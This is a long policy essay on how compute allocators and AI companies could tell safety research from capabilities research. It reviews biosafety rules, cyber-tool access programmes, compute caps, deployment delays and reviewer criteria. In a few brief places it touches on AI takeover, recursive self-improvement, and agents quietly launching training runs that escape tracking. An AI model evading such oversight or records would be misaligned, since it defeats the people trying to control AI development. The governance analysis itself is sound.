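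The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating that body, 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions and 16 January 2027 for the institutions' own committees. A suspension that began in 2025 continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. These projects were plausibly excluded in error, which is a reason for caution about copying the policy.

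The report also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such experiments. He thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Either is possible because the policy bans experiments with a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome and requires review of those with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but gives no number for either. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, such as treatments for a biological attack. But researchers can't easily tell in advance whether an experiment toward such a treatment will be allowed.

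### What carries over to compute awards

An allocator could usefully borrow the second condition, that an outcome matters only if it could do serious harm to society. The first condition alone would not work in computer security, where researchers routinely try to break things. A literal translation of the biology rule would forbid the kind of outcome the HAWK researcher sought. If both conditions are required, the HAWK project passes because nobody uses the scheme, so breaking it does no harm. A search for flaws in hospital software goes to review.

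The duty to halt also transfers well to compute allocation, where it is easier to enforce. A funding agency depends on a distant laboratory to stop an experiment, but an allocator that runs its own cluster can suspend an account within minutes. The allocator can't retrieve results that the team has already copied, so the duty has to begin when a result first looks dangerous, rather than after the team has finished checking it.

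An allocator has reason to audit applicants who report no concern. Careless or dishonest teams will tick "no" and skip the review, so an allocator that examines only flagged projects spends all its effort on the careful teams, who least need watching.

The timetable would need to be much shorter. A 90-day review would have taken 36 times as long as the HAWK work. The biology policy allows expedited review within 30 days, but only for emergencies and national security, and even 30 days is slow for research that a model can finish in a few days. A compute allocator would do better to keep one or two specialists on call and ask them a narrow question, such as whether the target is in use.

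For biological projects that run entirely on computers, the allocator may be the first body to ask about misuse. The US policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory with federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, which is much weaker than a review.

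A later safeguard has a similar gap. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new federal screening policy covers only researchers with federal grants. A privately funded team could therefore design a biological agent with donated compute and order the DNA without going through either federal check. An allocator that supports biological design has good reason to ask who will handle the results and where the laboratory work would happen.

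### Who counts as a defender

An allocator can restrict access to people it trusts instead of judging each project. Anthropic and OpenAI do this for their strongest security tools, but they identify defenders differently.

Anthropic chooses members for Project Glasswing mainly by what they protect. The project began with launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June 2026 Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access.

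OpenAI looks more at who the user is and what the user does. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company had shifted its emphasis from restricting what its models can do to verifying who may use their most sensitive abilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By June it offered three levels of access, which its help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, sets out by intended use.

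| Access | Who can get it | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | Organisations whose code many others depend on | Finding and fixing flaws in their software |
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | General users | Reviewing and patching code |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders in authorised environments | Confirming flaws, analysing malware and checking patches |
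| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Users who pass stronger verification, with extra controls on their accounts | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, says that even trusted users may not steal data, create malware or test a system without permission. The highest level of access still allows users to develop working attacks. At that level, a defender differs from an attacker largely in having the system owner's permission, which an allocator can ask to see in writing.

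Anthropic's test is hard to cheat, since a criminal can't easily become the maintainer of a national power company's software, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced tools, and it plans to extend access through a separate Cyber Verification Program for specific defensive tasks. A lone researcher can pass OpenAI's test, but the company can learn little from identity checks about what a person with a clean record will do next, so it has to rely more on monitoring.

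Neither test fits every useful project. An outside academic who wanted to attack HAWK would not have met Glasswing's main criterion, which is maintaining critical software. OpenAI also dedicates $10 million in model credits to defensive work, and is looking for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A newcomer to cryptography like the HAWK researcher would struggle to show such a record. If the target's designers or a body like NIST had openly invited attacks, an allocator could accept that invitation in place of a track record.

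### Conditions on the work and its results

Vetting reduces the chance that an attacker gets the compute, but it doesn't stop results from leaking or an honest team from publishing too soon. An allocator that owns a cluster can reduce leaks by isolating a project from the internet, limiting who sees the files and logging what leaves. It can do much less if it hands out general cloud credits, and almost nothing if, like the Foresight Institute, it pays for machines that people keep at home. Isolation also slows collaboration and may exclude small groups, so it seems excessive for a project like HAWK, where a thief would only have obtained an attack on a scheme that nobody used.

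A duty to tell the affected party first protects people only if that party can act. HAWK's designers could, and a few weeks were enough. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may already have hundreds of reports to read, and Anthropic is working on ways to make them easier to sort and act on. If a new way around guardrails works on many companies' models, the team has to tell all of them, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. This duty also needs a time limit, or a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

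Limits on publication can be partial. Anthropic published its full paper on HAWK, but its program accepts only HAWK-256 keys. An expert could still adapt the method, but the restriction makes misuse harder for someone who can only run other people's code. The restriction hardly mattered here, because the larger versions remain impractical to attack. It would matter more for a flaw in a common program that many users had not yet updated.

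The HAWK case is also good evidence for open publication. Anthropic's attack built on earlier work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had published a possible route that nobody could yet complete. If an allocator had kept their paper private, HAWK might have become a standard with the weakness still in it. The final step would not have stayed secret for long either. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached similar results later the same week, and Van Gent thinks only one modest step had been missing.

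Openness also lets people correct mistakes. In June 2026 another team published an attack on HAWK that would have been far more damaging if it had worked, but warned that it had not tested the attack's assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes using commercial AI models to build and test the method in about two days. One of the four assumptions failed, and Saarinen published a rebuttal ten days after the original paper. If only a few approved reviewers had seen the claim, it might have discredited HAWK for the wrong reason.

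Saarinen objects to restricting the tools as well as the results, and compares the closed American models to the US government's attempts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography. On this view, security improves when more people look for flaws, because AI can't find flaws that aren't there. The argument is stronger now because, as Cryptography Engineering notes, the world is replacing its old public-key systems, which makes this an especially good time to find out which replacements are weak.

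This argument is strongest when nobody is exposed to the flaw yet. It is weaker for the thousands of flaws that Glasswing's partners have found in working software, which attackers could exploit if they were published before a patch, and weakest in biology, where there may never be a patch. A sensible default would be to publish all results in full, but to delay those that affect systems in use and to review those that nobody could fix before they are released. Allocators that require open results would need to write that delay into their terms.

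### Protective and military research

"Defence" can mean protecting people from harm or serving the armed forces, and a call for compute applications may not specify which. In June 2025 the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) offered university and public-sector researchers time on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer. The call was for AI research in general, not safety research specifically, and one of its four priorities was "AI for defence and national security". Its selection criteria covered fit with the priorities, ambition and experience with large-scale computing, but not misuse. A project to protect hospitals from cyberattack and one to help aircraft find targets could both have been eligible under the defence priority.

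AI Forge, a US programme, is harder to classify because it covers AI safety topics. NSF and DARPA, the American military's research agency, chose 15 research challenges in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness after consulting AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. University teams are to work on them with "frontier-scale compute" and models. A rule based on topic would count almost all of this as safety research, but the programme's stated purpose is to advance AI for national security, including systems that keep working when an intelligent opponent attacks them. A method that stops hostile images from fooling a vision system could protect a driverless car from vandals, but it could also keep an armed drone on course while its target tried to confuse it.

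An allocator can separate many of these cases by asking whether the result would still be valuable if everyone had it, including an enemy. A patch for a widely used program passes this test because it protects each person who installs it without making anyone else less safe. Better targeting fails because much of its value depends on the other side not having it. Some military work also passes, such as reliable ways to keep weapons from acting without orders. If two hostile states both had these, civilians in both would probably be safer.

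A project with a military sponsor can be eligible, but the word "robustness" in its title isn't enough to show that it's protective. A safety allocator could fund the general method on condition that the team publishes it, and leave the defence budget to fund adapting it to a particular weapon.

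## Defining capabilities research inside AI companies

An outside allocator such as CAIS decides who may use a small, fixed pool of chips. Several proposals from 2026 would separate safety research from other work across a much larger resource, the entire computing budget of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some would limit the compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Work that counts as safety research would be exempt, so the company would have a strong reason to describe as much of its work as possible that way.

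The proposals are attempts at "pacing", or controlling how soon AI systems reach a given level of capability. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools for this. The letter did not specify a method. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't favor, and supporters claim benefits that might never appear.

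The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the government could begin by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. This rule would need no definition of safety research. It would prevent companies from training stronger models, but also from doing safety research on their own chips. The group sees it as a stopgap. A longer-lasting limit has to leave room for safety research, so someone has to decide what counts as safety research.

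### A short list of exemptions

Westover and Sheffield start from the broadest definition available, under which everything an AI company does is a capabilities activity, and then take some kinds of work out. They want the result to meet three requirements:

- If companies substantially cut the compute they spend on capabilities activities, AI progress should slow substantially.
- This should remain true when companies change or relabel their work to avoid the limit.
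- The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on where an activity belongs.

The last requirement is only that experts agree on which category a given experiment falls into. Reviewers often confuse this with the question of how much the experiment will help the next model, on which Westover and Sheffield accept that experts may disagree. They say the definition won't measure whether an activity ends up improving capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to do that.

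Their scheme sorts a company's work into four broad groups:

- Capabilities activities are the default. Training stronger models belongs here, as does looking for better ways to train them.
- Narrow safety activities are exempt, so that companies can use their remaining compute to make AI safer.
- Narrow product development is exempt too. A team that adapts an existing model to a hospital's booking system, for example, needn't be making the next model any stronger.
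- External access, which means letting customers and other outsiders use the models, is exempt because it spreads power and information about what the models can do.

The word "narrow" makes it harder for a company to claim an exemption for a project just because it has some safety benefit. The hypothetical self-checking project, which reduced false statements but also raised the model's mathematics score, would probably count as capabilities research.

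Westover and Sheffield write, "False-positives are better than false-negatives". They are testing for capabilities research, so a false positive is harmless work that the definition wrongly counts as capabilities. If that work is safety research, the mistake is a false exclusion. A false negative is capabilities work that the definition misses, which becomes a false inclusion if the work is counted as safety research.

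They also think that how an activity is classified hardly matters if it uses very little compute. A researcher who runs a few chips for an afternoon can't change the total much, so not having to classify such jobs saves reviewers a great deal of work. But a company could split one large project into hundreds of small ones, so an auditor would still have to add up related jobs.

If the definition proves too difficult to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. That would make a cap much easier to enforce, but dropping the safety exemption would make safety teams compete with capabilities teams for compute. Suppose a company may use 15 units of compute on everything that counts as capabilities, and its safety team needs 2. The exemption leaves all 15 units for the capabilities teams. Dropping it would leave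 them only 13 and give managers who want a better product a new reason to refuse the safety team's requests. A regulator who dropped the exemption would probably need to guarantee safety research a share of compute.

### Counting mixed work as capabilities

Dean and Larsen published their rule on 17 November, the same day as Westover and Sheffield's proposal, and Larsen had commented on a draft of that proposal. The two have the same purpose, but a reviewer using Westover and Sheffield's definition matches an activity to a category, while a reviewer using Dean and Larsen's rule considers the activity's effects. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.

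Capabilities research clearly includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. The wording is less consistent for borderline cases. Capabilities compute includes anything with "any positive capabilities effects", but the exempt category covers research with "minimal" effects on capabilities, and the company's internal use of models counts as safety if it has no "significant" effects on them. An interpretability project with a one in a hundred chance of suggesting a slightly faster design would count as capabilities research under the first standard but meet the other two.

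Dean and Larsen don't think the exact wording matters much, as long as no company can use exempt compute to make large capability gains. So the rule is probably less strict in practice than the word "any" implies. It would still exclude a project with an obvious capability gain, no matter how much it also improved safety.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the rule with a sample disclosure, a statement a company might publish every two weeks about how it used its chips. They also show how the same company might look after shifting compute away from capabilities research. The figures are invented and given as percentages of the company's total compute.

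| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Other research and development | 4 | 11 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Idle chips | 7 | 7 |

Another 2 percent in the first column goes to customers but also feeds back into training, for example when the company trains a new model on its customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen count this as capabilities compute, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent before the change, compared with 20 percent afterwards.

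In the first column, 4 of the 68 points for research and development, or about 6 percent, go to work other than capabilities. That happens to match Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share for one week in July, although the company may have used a different definition. After the change, the share is 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent. Customers still gain more than safety does, getting 32 of the 46 points that capabilities research loses, while other research gets 7.

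To produce such figures, the company would log every job with its GPU hours, owner, code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a safety test and the agent launches a training run, the run might look like an unrelated project without a record of that link. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute, so outsiders could see how it had interpreted the rule. An independent auditor would check the rest.

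A company could relabel enough capabilities research to easily meet a minimum share for safety while barely changing its capabilities figure. If the company moved 4 points of capabilities work into other research, that category would double from 4 to 8, but capabilities research would fall only from 64 to 60.

Under a cap, the damage depends on how much the extra compute speeds up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for progress in AI software:

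progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose labour stays the same and capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the company's compute. Since (19/64)^0.45 is about 0.58, progress continues at 58 percent of its old speed. If the company has hidden another 4 percentage points of capabilities research in an exempt category, the true share is 23 percent and progress continues at 63 percent of its old speed, so the relabelling has undone about an eighth of the slowdown. But AI agents supply part of the labour and need compute to run, so both the slowdown and the effect of relabelling could be larger.

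Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would add roughly a year before an "intelligence explosion", very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

### Waiting before using a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people intervening in or understanding the process. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days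 before using it to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

This rule limits which AI models staff can use for capabilities research. During the wait, they can still spend any amount of compute on capabilities research with older models. They can also use the new model for other purposes, such as writing contracts, answering customers and studying AI safety.

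The exemption for safety research therefore depends on how people interpret "used to enhance". The phrase most naturally refers to the user's aim, so an engineer would be barred from asking the new model to make training faster, but a safety researcher could ask it for ways to make a future model less deceptive. If the resulting method also makes that future model better at mathematics, the researcher has arguably enhanced its capabilities without trying to. Amodei's wording is unclear about that case, but under Dean and Larsen's, the project would be capabilities research.

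Wrongly describing a project as safety research does less damage under a short wait than under a compute cap. The project gets the new model 14 days early, and after that every capabilities team can use it. Under a cap, the project would keep its extra compute for as long as the company got away with the description. But a longer wait would give such projects a longer head start, and a 14-day wait is too short for anyone to expect it to have a large effect.

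Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and they are likely to overstate the effect of the longer wait because they assume that wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

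annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter version. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, a saved version of a model during or after training. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and 90 later, it could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. This exempts much less than Amodei's rule does. Staff could test whether the model lies, but they couldn't ask it to help invent a better lie detector. A reviewer would find it easier to tell testing from everything else than to tell safety research from capabilities research.

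Annawang would let the company keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If the wait blocked further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would pile up unused until the wait ended.

### A minimum share for published safety research

The AI Futures Project proposed a different approach in August, three months before Dean and Larsen's rule appeared on its website. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results. Auditors would mainly check that the work was public, and would rarely have to decide whether it counted as safety research.

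The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for not having a regulator decide which research counts as safety research. A company knows far more about its research than a regulator does, and most research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities. Publication is supposed to deter the company from using the reserved compute for capabilities research, because the company would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

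The group's best guess is that the scheme would be phased in. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most of the code. A regulator would adjust the terms until the scheme produced a good deal of safety progress and little capability progress, then raise the minimum to around 25 percent.

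Having to publish everything could make the research less useful. Safety experiments are most informative when run on a company's best model with its real training code, but a company won't allow that if it then has to give the code to competitors. The proposal therefore lets researchers withhold some material agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors, who would see the complete records, would make sure that any capability gains still became public.

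Publication does not prevent accidental spillover, and it lets every competitor benefit at once. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that uses 70 percent of its compute for customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capabilities research. It assumes that the safety research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5 percent would, which doubles the compute effectively advancing capabilities. Each unit of safety research therefore counts as a fifth of a unit of capabilities research, the same ratio that Gan assumes.

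A minimum for safety compute also does not by itself slow capabilities research, because a company could take the compute from its customers instead. In Gan's model, new capabilities then arrive on the same dates unless the safety work has spillover. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by also setting a minimum for customers, which leaves little compute for anything else.

Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The nonprofit, rather than the company, would then have to decide which projects count as safety research. If its eligibility list were as broad as the one in NAIRR's first call, it could end up supporting a lot of ordinary machine learning with compute that the law had reserved for safety.

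The group thinks another scheme might work about as well. Auditors would confirm that the company had used the reserved compute for safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. The company could keep its results private, but the auditors would have to make both of these judgements, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

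### Resilience and wider use of existing AI

IFP would restrict less research and accept more kinds of work in its place. Its August 2026 report proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work. IFP does not think the evidence justifies this yet, but wants the plans to be ready.

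Some of the compute would go to research that makes further automation safer, including work on AI models themselves, such as alignment and monitoring, and work on societal resilience, or helping society withstand harm that AI might cause. IFP recommends public investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity for the same purpose. The rest would go to using existing AI more widely, by providing more service to customers and developing new applications. IFP's example of a new application is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

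This makes the definition of safety research less important. A company that crossed a threshold could move people from automated AI research to a vaccine project or a tool for patching software without anyone having to decide whether either counted as AI safety. A project like the Android malware detector on the CAIS cluster, which a narrow definition might exclude, would be welcome.

The difficult distinction in IFP's proposal is between dangerous automated research and everything else, which includes a good deal of capabilities research. AlphaFold, for example, was a large advance in what AI could do in one field. IFP says paced development might still improve capabilities much faster than today, so it would regard as a success some capabilities work that Dean and Larsen would count against the cap. IFP leaves the details to guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a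 US government body. Those guidelines would also cover how to divide resources between capabilities research and techniques for alignment and control.

### Four borderline activities

The proposals differ most on work that companies already do a lot of. The table applies the general wording of each proposal, and a company and its auditor could reasonably dispute several entries. The Amodei column covers only what staff may do with a new model during the wait, because his rule limits nothing else.

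| Activity | Westover and Sheffield | Dean and Larsen | Amodei | AI Futures Project minimum share | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Exempt if narrowly about safety | Depends on what the results are for | Allowed | Count if published | Favoured when they reduce risk |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Probably exempt if separate from other training | Exempt if separate; a mixed run is capabilities | Allowed | Counts if published | Favoured |
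| Interpretability at scale | Doubtful | Exempt only if the capability gain is minimal | Allowed if the aim is safety | Counts, though some code may stay private | Favoured |
| Automated safety research | Very doubtful | Capabilities if the agents or results have wider uses | Allowed if the aim is safety | Counts if published | Favoured, but could itself cross a threshold |

An activity's name is a poor guide to whether it is safety or capabilities research. Evaluations, for example, can be either. Before releasing a model, a company might test whether it can help someone make a weapon, and use the result only to decide on safeguards. The same company might run a programming test every night to choose between two training methods. Dean and Larsen put all evaluations under internal use of models, then divide that use into safety and capabilities. The weapons test would be safety. The programming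 test would be capabilities, even if the company called it a safety evaluation, because it supports the training of a stronger model.

The new model is being tested in both cases, so under Amodei's rule the company could run the weapons test on the first day. The company would break the rule if it had the new model grade the answers of a successor in training, since the new model would then be helping to build a more capable one. Small evaluations use too little compute to matter much to Westover and Sheffield, but tests in which hundreds of agents work for days would matter.

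Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems an easier case. Teaching a model not to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't make it better at anything else, and may make it slightly worse. But companies often teach refusals in the same training run that makes a model better at following instructions. If a run used 100,000 GPU hours and a tenth of the examples were about refusals, Dean and Larsen's rule would count all 100,000 hours as capabilities. To get the exemption, a company would have to run the refusal training separately, which would probably cost more but also make the safety work easier to measure.

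The company could get a similar result with a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Running it would fall under the sample disclosure's category for misuse checks, so it wouldn't count towards the capabilities total. Westover and Sheffield's exemptions might cover refusal training as either safety or product development, in which case nobody would need to decide which it is. Refusal training suits the published share less well, because a full set of refusal examples would help other safety teams but also anyone looking for requests the company had forgotten.

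Interpretability research once used so little compute that its classification hardly mattered. Classification matters now for projects that train tools to read all of a leading model's internal activity, because they need far more compute. The findings on induction heads later helped other researchers design faster models, and a reviewer who took "any positive capabilities effects" literally could use that history to exclude most of the field. If the threshold were "minimal" effects, a project that only describes what a model is doing would probably qualify, while one that uses the same tools during training to make the model more accurate would not.

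Either project would qualify for the published share, because auditors would mainly check that the project was public. However, interpretability results can reveal how a company's model works, and the AI Futures Project would let companies withhold that information. The more a project reveals about a company's best model, the more of it the company will want to keep private, and the less publication will discourage capabilities research.

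The proposals differ most on automated safety research. If a company used its newest model to run 1,000 agents that look for ways to reduce deception, Amodei's rule would allow this immediately because the aim is safety. Annawang's stricter version would forbid it until the wait was over. Dean and Larsen's rule would exempt the work only if neither the agents nor their discoveries advanced capabilities much, which is unlikely if the same agents can work on other problems. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false exclusion seems to lead to the same result as Dean and Larsen's rule.

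IFP wants to encourage research on model safety and to limit automated AI research above some threshold. The project could count as both, since its agents would be automating safety research. IFP's report proposes that government guidelines specify how much human oversight automated research needs. Sensible guidelines might allow the agents if people reviewed what they did and could stop them.

The agents that Chen and colleagues built have already outdone experienced researchers on several alignment failures. If a cap counted all such work as capabilities research, this false exclusion would force companies to choose between agents that make models safer and agents that make them more profitable. But a false inclusion would also do the most harm in this area, because an exempt team could develop exactly the tools that the cap was meant to slow. A company could reduce the conflict by exempting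 runs that apply finished agents to a safety problem and counting the development of the agents as capabilities research.

### Restricting models instead of research

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict a company's internal deployment of new models than move compute out of capabilities research. He discusses such restrictions mostly as part of a system in which people assess each model's risk. Restricting deployment could avoid much of the difficulty of defining capabilities research, because a company can check its logs to see which model did a piece of work, even when people disagree about the work's purpose.

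Brinton takes the idea furthest in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI research and development either*, proposing that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Auditors would not need to define safety research, and the public would see each model before the company used it to help build the next one. But safety researchers would lose access to unreleased models as assistants, and a company in a hurry would have a new reason to release a model early. Brinton accepts that the rule wouldn't be enough on its own to pace AI development.

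The AI Futures Project had considered a related limit in August, under which only models at least nine months old could carry out or assist AI research. Ideally, the limit would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, so it would again need the old definition. The group would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests allowing safety research only on the published share of a company's compute, so that the company could no longer describe private capabilities work as safety research.

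In a November post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland responds to such proposals by arguing that a regulator would still need verified records of how companies use their compute. An auditor has to know that no hidden cluster is running a restricted model, and that the company isn't getting research from a model it has released to outsiders. This is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one for defining capabilities research, since a company could log the model and location of every job without sorting the jobs into safety and capabilities. Sorting them becomes necessary only if safety research gets an exemption.

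Lifland also objects to rules that delay only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and the company could apply them all at once when it ended. A limit on research compute also slows the discovery of those methods.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, answer Hubinger more directly. They judge compute caps to be about as good as delays on internal deployment, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while they expect a delay to bring longer-term benefits. They think the two are close enough that supporters should push for whichever is much more feasible. Both belong to the circle that proposed the caps, so their willingness to accept the alternative is more persuasive than their slight preference for their own.

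Tadepalli's formula gives a reason to combine a cap with a delay, because a cap reduces the compute and a delay reduces the quality of the AI labour. The evaluator METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, which would favour restricting the models. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. With that extra compute included, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, a rule about models would leave much of it unaffected. But the argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and figures for the actual growth in its research compute would be better evidence.

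Lifland reports that instead of caps, Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a similar system as its ideal. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient training method would get credit for the lower risk, and nobody would have to decide whether the switch was safety research.

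The group saw several drawbacks in such a system. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas it is fairly easy to see that a company has spent compute on something forbidden. A company under a monthly limit would also concentrate on keeping that month's risk low, and might neglect research that takes years to make AI safer. That research could still need dedicated compute and a rule about who may use it.

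## Review criteria and the reliability of reviewers

Reviewers apply an allocator's published scope to proposals, usually by scoring each one against a short list of criteria. Those lists rarely mention capability spillover, and experienced safety researchers often disagree about the same proposal. An allocator can partly correct for both problems by asking applicants directly about capabilities and by choosing carefully how to combine reviewers' verdicts.

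### From eligibility statement to final panel

Applicants to the first round of the Alignment Project, the fund AISI leads, began with an eligibility statement. They confirmed that their organisation was an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company, that they had authority to apply on its behalf, and that they would supply information for background checks. The statement did not cover the research itself, so a team could complete it truthfully and then propose a project unrelated to safety.

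The research came in with the expression of interest, a short form that covered the problem, the deliverables, the budget and the team's five most relevant past outputs. AISI scored it on five criteria:

- Relevance: the project fits the programme's objectives and addresses a well-defined problem.
- Feasibility: the plan is realistic for the time and money available.
- Innovation: the approach is original and more than a small improvement on existing work.
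- Actionability: the project will produce tangible results that other people can use.
- Team and resources: the researchers have the right experience, and the budget is reasonable.

Whether a project counts as safety research is mostly a question of relevance, which reviewers judge together with how clearly the applicant has described the problem. A proposal can therefore lose marks under the same heading because it is vague or because it isn't safety research. Reviewers also had little time to tell these cases apart. The programme received more than 800 applications, and the timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the first results, so reviewers would have had to assess more than 100 applications a day to meet it.

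Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks developing a full proposal and budget with their research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the finished proposals. This separation is sensible because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed and may have stopped noticing its flaws.

But the sponsor knows more about the project than anyone on the panel, including what else the method might be good for. An allocator could use that knowledge without giving the sponsor a vote. It could ask each sponsor for a short written account of the capability gains the team expects or has already seen, and pass it to the panel.

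### What the criteria reward

Thinking Machines uses four criteria for its safety grants. Two are relevance and feasibility. A third, construct validity, applies only to proposals for evaluations. The fourth, simplicity and generality, covers how easily other people could implement the method, reproduce it and apply it in different settings.

The first call of the NAIRR Pilot had six criteria, most of them about whether the team was ready to use a large computer.

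| What reviewers assess | Alignment Project, first stage | Thinking Machines | NAIRR Pilot, first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the subject | Relevance | Relevance | Fit with the call's theme |
| Chance of success | Feasibility | Feasibility | Technical feasibility; readiness for near-term progress |
| Merit of the idea | Innovation | Construct validity, for evaluations only | No separate criterion |
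| Usefulness to others | Actionability | Simplicity and generality | No separate criterion |
| Team and computing needs | Team and resources | Part of feasibility | Need for the computers; experience; estimated requirements |
| Capability spillover | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion |

AISI comes closest to asking about spillover under feasibility, where it asks applicants to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies". In context, these are risks to the project, such as a dataset arriving late, so an applicant could answer fully without mentioning capabilities.

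Some of the criteria may even favour projects with a large spillover. A method that is simple, general and easy to reproduce is also easy for a capabilities team to adopt. Under its actionability criterion, AISI asks applicants to consider the needs of industry, which include better products as well as safer ones. The hypothetical self-checking project would do well on all of these, because it has a working pilot, it would apply to almost any language model, and companies would want it. Its eight extra points in mathematics would make it look more promising under every list in the table.

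### Asking about capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, published a questionnaire that does ask. They wrote it for researchers who want to analyse how their own papers affect existential risk, but an allocator could put the same questions to applicants. Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and general capability:

1. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
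2. How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
3. Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
4. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions?
5. Is success at the task strongly linked, in people, to general cognitive ability or education?
6. Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other advances in AI?

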